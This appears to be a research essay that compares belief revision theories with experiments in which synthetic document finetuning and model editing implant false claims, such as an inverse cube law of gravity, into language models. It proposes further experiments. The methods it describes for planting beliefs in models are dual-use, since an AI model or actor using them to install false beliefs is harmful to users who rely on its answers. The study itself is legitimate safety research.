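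Some versions of the theory allow an outcome between accepting and rejecting a sentence. In *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions* (2023), an agent given a sentence at the second level of credibility does not come to believe it but gives up its negation, and so ends up with no opinion. That might describe the small Llama model whose probe reading for the cake claim rose from 0.09 to 0.47. It does not describe the gravity model, which gives opposite answers depending on the task rather than being undecided.

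Relative success also forbids side effects when the agent rejects a claim, since K∘φ = K means that no other belief changes either. SDF can make a model bring up the implanted subject unprompted and can blur its distinction between real and invented things. These effects are weaker evidence against the theory than they seem, because training on mathematics problems also blurred a model's distinction between true and false, so some of the damage may have nothing to do with the claim. A fairer test would take a claim that the model rejects after training and compare the model with a control trained on as many documents about something unrelated. If beliefs close to the rejected claim changed more than they did in the control, the training would have changed some of the model's beliefs without making it accept the claim, which relative success forbids.

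The theory does better with claims that the model has no reason to doubt. Hansson and colleagues show that vacuity corresponds to the condition that C, the set of credible sentences, contains every sentence consistent with the agent's beliefs. Claims about events after the model's training cutoff are the nearest equivalent, and SDF implants them well. However, unmodified models often favored these claims already, so implanting them is not a demanding test.

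### The same claim in other words

Extensionality requires an agent to treat equivalent sentences alike. Locate-and-edit methods clearly violate this, since MEMIT treats the same fact stated in reverse order as a separate fact. SDF is less sensitive to word order, but the form of the text still matters, since varied documents worked better than paraphrases in indirect tasks.

This failure concerns a requirement of the theory. Hansson and colleagues prove that, for a consistent K, an operator is credibility-limited with a set C closed under logical equivalence if and only if it satisfies six conditions, including relative success and extensionality.

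### Whether an explanation makes a claim credible

Strict improvement is an additional condition, which requires that if an agent accepts φ, and φ implies ψ, the agent would also accept ψ as an input by itself. The cubic law implies that gravity does not follow an inverse square law, so an agent willing to accept the first statement must be willing to accept the second. The version with core beliefs satisfies this condition automatically, because a core that ruled out ψ would also rule out φ.

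Strict improvement is easy to confuse with generalisation, which Slocum and colleagues tested by asking whether a model trained on a claim also believes its consequences. Strict improvement concerns a second training run, in which the model reads only about the consequence. The main SDF studies do not compare the two runs. Ge and colleagues edited both abstract and specific facts about the same animals, but their pairs cannot test strict improvement because "a cat is a kind of plant" does not imply "a British Shorthair is a kind of dog".

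Logicians disagree about whether a rational agent should satisfy strict improvement. *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (Booth and Varzinczak, 2026) gives the example of someone who says that their five-year-old nephew had lunch with King Charles today. A listener might reject this, but accept it if told both that the lunch happened and that the King visited a local school today. The two claims together imply the first, so this sensible listener violates strict improvement. Booth and Varzinczak credit Schwind with first raising this objection to credibility-limited revision, in 2025.

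They replace the condition with weaker ones, including a rule that if two sentences are credible, so is the statement that at least one of them is true. This rule predicts that a listener who rejects the bare claim about lunch, but accepts it together with the school visit, must reject the claim together with a denial of the visit. If both combinations were credible, the statement that at least one of them is true would be credible too, and that statement is equivalent to the bare claim.

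The dispute matters for SDF because SDF documents supply explanations along with the claim. If explanations can make a claim credible, a model that accepts a claim after SDF might not have accepted the claim alone.

An experiment could test this with four sets of documents for each claim, all stating the claim equally often:

| Version | Content of the documents |
|---|---|
| Bare | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
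| Explained | The same, and a second force keeps the planets' years at their observed lengths |
| Denied | The same, and no other force affects the planets' years |
| Padded | The same, and an unrelated fact of similar length |

The test questions would be the same for all four versions and would never mention a second force. Under strict improvement, a model that accepts the explained version must also accept the bare one. Under the weaker conditions, a model may accept the explained version but not the bare one, but then it must not accept the denied version either. The padded version tests whether extra text of any kind has the same effect as an explanation.

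With 40 claims in each version, researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 70% acceptance and 40%. At the earlier rate of $80 for 40,000 documents, the texts would cost about $12,800. The researchers should also repeat the experiment with more documents. If the bare version then reached the same acceptance rate, the explanation would have reduced the training needed without determining whether the model accepted the claims.

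### Repeated inputs

All of this assumes that a credible set exists. According to the theory, for a fixed K, if φ is not credible then K∘φ = K. Presenting φ leaves both the beliefs and the credible set unchanged, so repeating it any number of times has no effect.

Later versions of the theory track more than the set of sentences an agent believes, since its readiness to change its mind could shift while its beliefs stay the same. A rejected input still has no effect in these versions. In the one that *On Limited Non-Prioritised Belief Revision Operators with Dynamic Scope* (2021) sets out, the agent either comes to believe the input or stays as it was.

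The dose results contradict this if each document counts as an input, because scores for egregious claims kept rising as the number of documents grew to 40,000. If the whole training run counts as a single input instead, runs with 2,000 and 40,000 documents about the same claim are different inputs, and credibility would depend on the amount of training as well as the claim. It would also have to depend on the method, since AlphaEdit failed with claims that SDF implanted easily.

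*Improvement Operators* (Konieczny and Pino Pérez, 2008) describes an agent that can come to believe an input through repetition. The agent ranks possible worlds by plausibility and believes whatever is true in all the worlds at the top level. A new input moves the worlds in which it is true up by one level relative to the others, which may not be enough for the agent to believe it. In place of the success postulate, the paper requires that for every consistent input φ there is some number n such that the agent believes φ after receiving it n times.

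Suppose the cake claim starts one level below the top, and the cubic law starts three levels down, with other laws of gravity on the levels between. The two theories then differ as follows:

| Times received | Cake, credibility-limited | Gravity, credibility-limited | Cake, improvement | Gravity, improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Disbelieves | Disbelieves | Disbelieves | Disbelieves |
| 1 | Believes | Disbelieves | Undecided | Disbelieves |
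| 2 | Believes | Disbelieves | Believes | Disbelieves |
| 3 | Believes | Disbelieves | Believes | Undecided |
| 4 | Believes | Disbelieves | Believes | Believes |

An improvement agent cannot go from disbelief to belief in one step, because worlds where the claim is true must first become as plausible as worlds where it is false. Someone who tested this agent after two inputs would find that it accepts the cake claim and rejects the cubic law, and might conclude that the law is incredible to it.

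*Credibility-Limited Improvement Operators* (Booth, Fermé and colleagues, 2014) combines credibility-limited revision with improvement operators. The agent accepts a credible input immediately. An input that is not credible becomes more plausible, and enough repetition can make it credible. The paper gives the example of an amateur painter who doubts that a picture is good. After several people praise it, the painter begins to take the possibility seriously, and one more compliment is enough to convince them.

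The combined theory predicts that an agent accepts one kind of claim at the first input and another only after a delay. The SDF results do not show this difference. Even the plausible claims that models initially rejected took thousands of documents to implant, and four amounts of training are too few to reveal a sudden break. If only sentences consistent with the agent's current beliefs count as credible, the combined theory becomes a form of improvement, and that special case is closer to the data.

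### Bayesian updating

Bayesian agents hold beliefs in degrees and adjust them by the strength of the evidence:

log-odds after = log-odds before + Σ ln [P(document | claim true) / P(document | claim false)]

If documents are independent and each is 0.1% more probable when the claim is true, each adds about 0.001 to a Bayesian agent's log-odds for the claim. A claim that starts at log-odds of −2 reaches even odds after about 2,000 documents, and one that starts at −10 after about 10,000. As with improvement operators, the less plausible claim is accepted later. The agent refuses a claim forever only if the claim's initial probability is exactly zero, and the formula that turns a language model's scores into probabilities never gives exactly zero.

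The arithmetic fits the dose data, but models do not weigh evidence as a rational reader would. A rational reader who realised that all the synthetic documents came from one description would count them as little more than a single source. Such a reader would also learn almost nothing from a plausible claim in a document labelled as fake, whereas models still learned the claim.

In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) made the comparison with a Bayesian agent exact. They used the Wikidata database to build an artificial world in which some facts make others more likely. For instance, where someone studied affects their probable occupation. They trained a small language model (83 million parameters) on 204 million tokens of sentences about this world and fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences. They then edited facts in the language model with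 rank-1 LoRA and compared its probabilities with the Bayesian model's.

The Bayesian model learns by counting. In a simplified version with two possible answers, where the old answer has appeared m times and the new one n times, the probability of the new answer is

P(new) = (1 + n) / (2 + m + n)

The new answer needs 113 appearances to reach a probability of 0.95 if the old answer has appeared 5 times, and 968 if the old answer has appeared 50 times. Hase and colleagues allow for this by giving each edit a weight, either 1,000 observations or the smallest number that brings the new fact to 0.95. Most editing tests treat the new fact as certain and don't specify how much evidence supports it.

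The formula also shows how far fine-tuning departs from counting. Suppose a model has seen the inverse square law a million times, which is only a guess, and is then fine-tuned on 40,000 statements of the cubic law. A counting agent would give the cubic law a probability of about 4%, but the gravity model used that law to solve problems. Fine-tuning seems to give recent text far more weight than its share of everything the model has read, so compared with a counting agent, models take up absurd claims surprisingly readily.

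In the experiment by Hase and colleagues, the edited model always gave the new answer to the question it was edited on, but it almost always failed to update related answers correctly. One edit moved the writer Grace Stone Coates to a different university. In the artificial world, this should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the edited model did not make this change. Among all edits that should have changed a related answer, it agreed with the Bayesian model on that answer 1% of the time, and its average error on the related probabilities rose from 0.34 to 0.59.

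The model was also incoherent before the edits. The probabilities of a sentence and its negation should add up to 1, and the model's average error on this rule was 0.22 before editing and 0.23 afterwards. This incoherence is also a problem for the AGM family of theories, because closure assumes that an agent believes everything its beliefs imply.

Improvement operators match the dose data best of the three theories. They allow a claim to become more plausible before the agent accepts it, and the agent takes longer to accept claims that start out less plausible. They also do not assume that the agent judges its sources sensibly. Log-odds are still the better scale for measuring the gains, because improvement operators distinguish only belief, disbelief and indecision.

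Improvement operators are far from a perfect match for how language models behave. An operator gives the twentieth reading of a document as much force as the first, but models learned less about egregious claims from a few repeated documents than from many different ones. Under an operator, input supporting a claim should never lower its standing, but a prompt asserting an egregious claim did so in models already trained on that claim. Operators also guarantee that every claim is eventually accepted, which has not been tested in models.

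### Whether there is an agent to persuade

These theories all describe agents, and Hase and colleagues doubt that language models are agents. A model learns from text by millions of people who disagree with one another. It may be better described as a simulator of whichever author the context suggests. An edit would then change the beliefs of some simulated authors and leave others unchanged. That would explain the gravity model's behavior. Given a physics problem, it would simulate a student applying the textbook formula, but when asked to find errors, it would simulate a fact-checker whose beliefs the training didn't change.

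A model might also be more like a database, which stores what people put into it and has no aim of keeping it consistent. Hase and colleagues note, against both pictures, that training from human feedback rewards truthful and consistent answers to some extent, but they think nobody knows how far this has given models beliefs of their own. When an edit fails to spread, the cause could therefore be the editing method, the model's limited ability to stay coherent, or its tendency to imitate its training text.

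Their most direct challenge is that models may never have learned to revise beliefs. A model can learn to predict a fixed body of text without learning to update its earlier beliefs when it gets new information. Editing, as a few more steps of the same training, would then have no revision process to activate. They mention one sign to the contrary, which is that Krasheninnikov and colleagues found models can learn to make more use of definitions carrying a reliable tag.

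Part of the later SDF work can serve as a reply to the critique, though it was not designed as one. Slocum and colleagues, who cite the critique as an influence on their tests of belief depth, found that implanting a false law of gravity changed a model's estimates about distant planets. Implanted claims can evidently spread further than they did in the 83-million-parameter model, and Hase and colleagues had expected that a larger model might do better. But SDF documents state many consequences outright, and a change in related answers does not show that the change was the right size. Applying the Bayesian benchmark to a model trained with SDF would test whether it was.

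Hase and colleagues also point out that developers want to be able to correct any belief, however firmly the model holds it, and that this aim is incompatible with wanting the model to resist falsehoods from untrustworthy users. An AGM agent meets the first aim, and a credibility-limited agent comes closer to meeting the second. Hase and colleagues suggest that developers might reasonably not require any revision process to handle claims as extreme as 2 + 2 = 5.

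### The case for "de facto" limits

Someone could accept all these doubts about agency and still apply the theory, because it doesn't require an inner judge. In their proof that operators satisfying their conditions are credibility-limited, Hansson and colleagues define the credible set as the sentences that the operator accepts. A model would therefore have "de facto" credibility limits, whatever mechanism produced them, if a fixed training procedure consistently implanted some claims and left the model's beliefs unchanged after others.

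Such a description could be useful even if it were only approximate. A researcher using a standard training recipe wants to know which false beliefs it will implant, and a claim's log probability before training already gives a fair indication. The limit moves with the number of documents, but that doesn't count against the description. A person with standards of credibility may dismiss a rumour at first and believe it after reading a hundred independent reports.

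The opposing case is strongest when the limit on what a model accepts moves for reasons unrelated to evidence. The learning rate sets how far each training step changes the weights. Doubling it adds no evidence for the cubic law, since the documents are the same, but it could lead the model to accept the claim. Adapter rank and the cap on the size of a MEMIT edit raise the same difficulty. If the boundary of the credible set depends on such settings, it describes the tool rather than the credibility of the claims.

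Models assign some claims lower probability than others. The editing tool can set the cutoff for which claims are accepted, while the model determines how they rank. If training adds the same amount to every claim's log-odds, a stronger setting moves the cutoff further down the same ranking, so each setting's credible set contains those of weaker settings.

Even the ranking of claims by how readily models accept them differs between methods. Claims about events after the training cutoff were among the easiest to implant with SDF but did poorly when Sutradhar and Roger put them in a special tag in the prompt.

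Researchers could test whether a limit on uptake belongs to the model by implanting the same claims with several methods and learning rates, then ranking the claims by their gain in log-odds. If the same implausible claims gained least under every setting, the choice of method or learning rate would not explain the pattern, and "credibility" would describe a property of the model beyond its prior.
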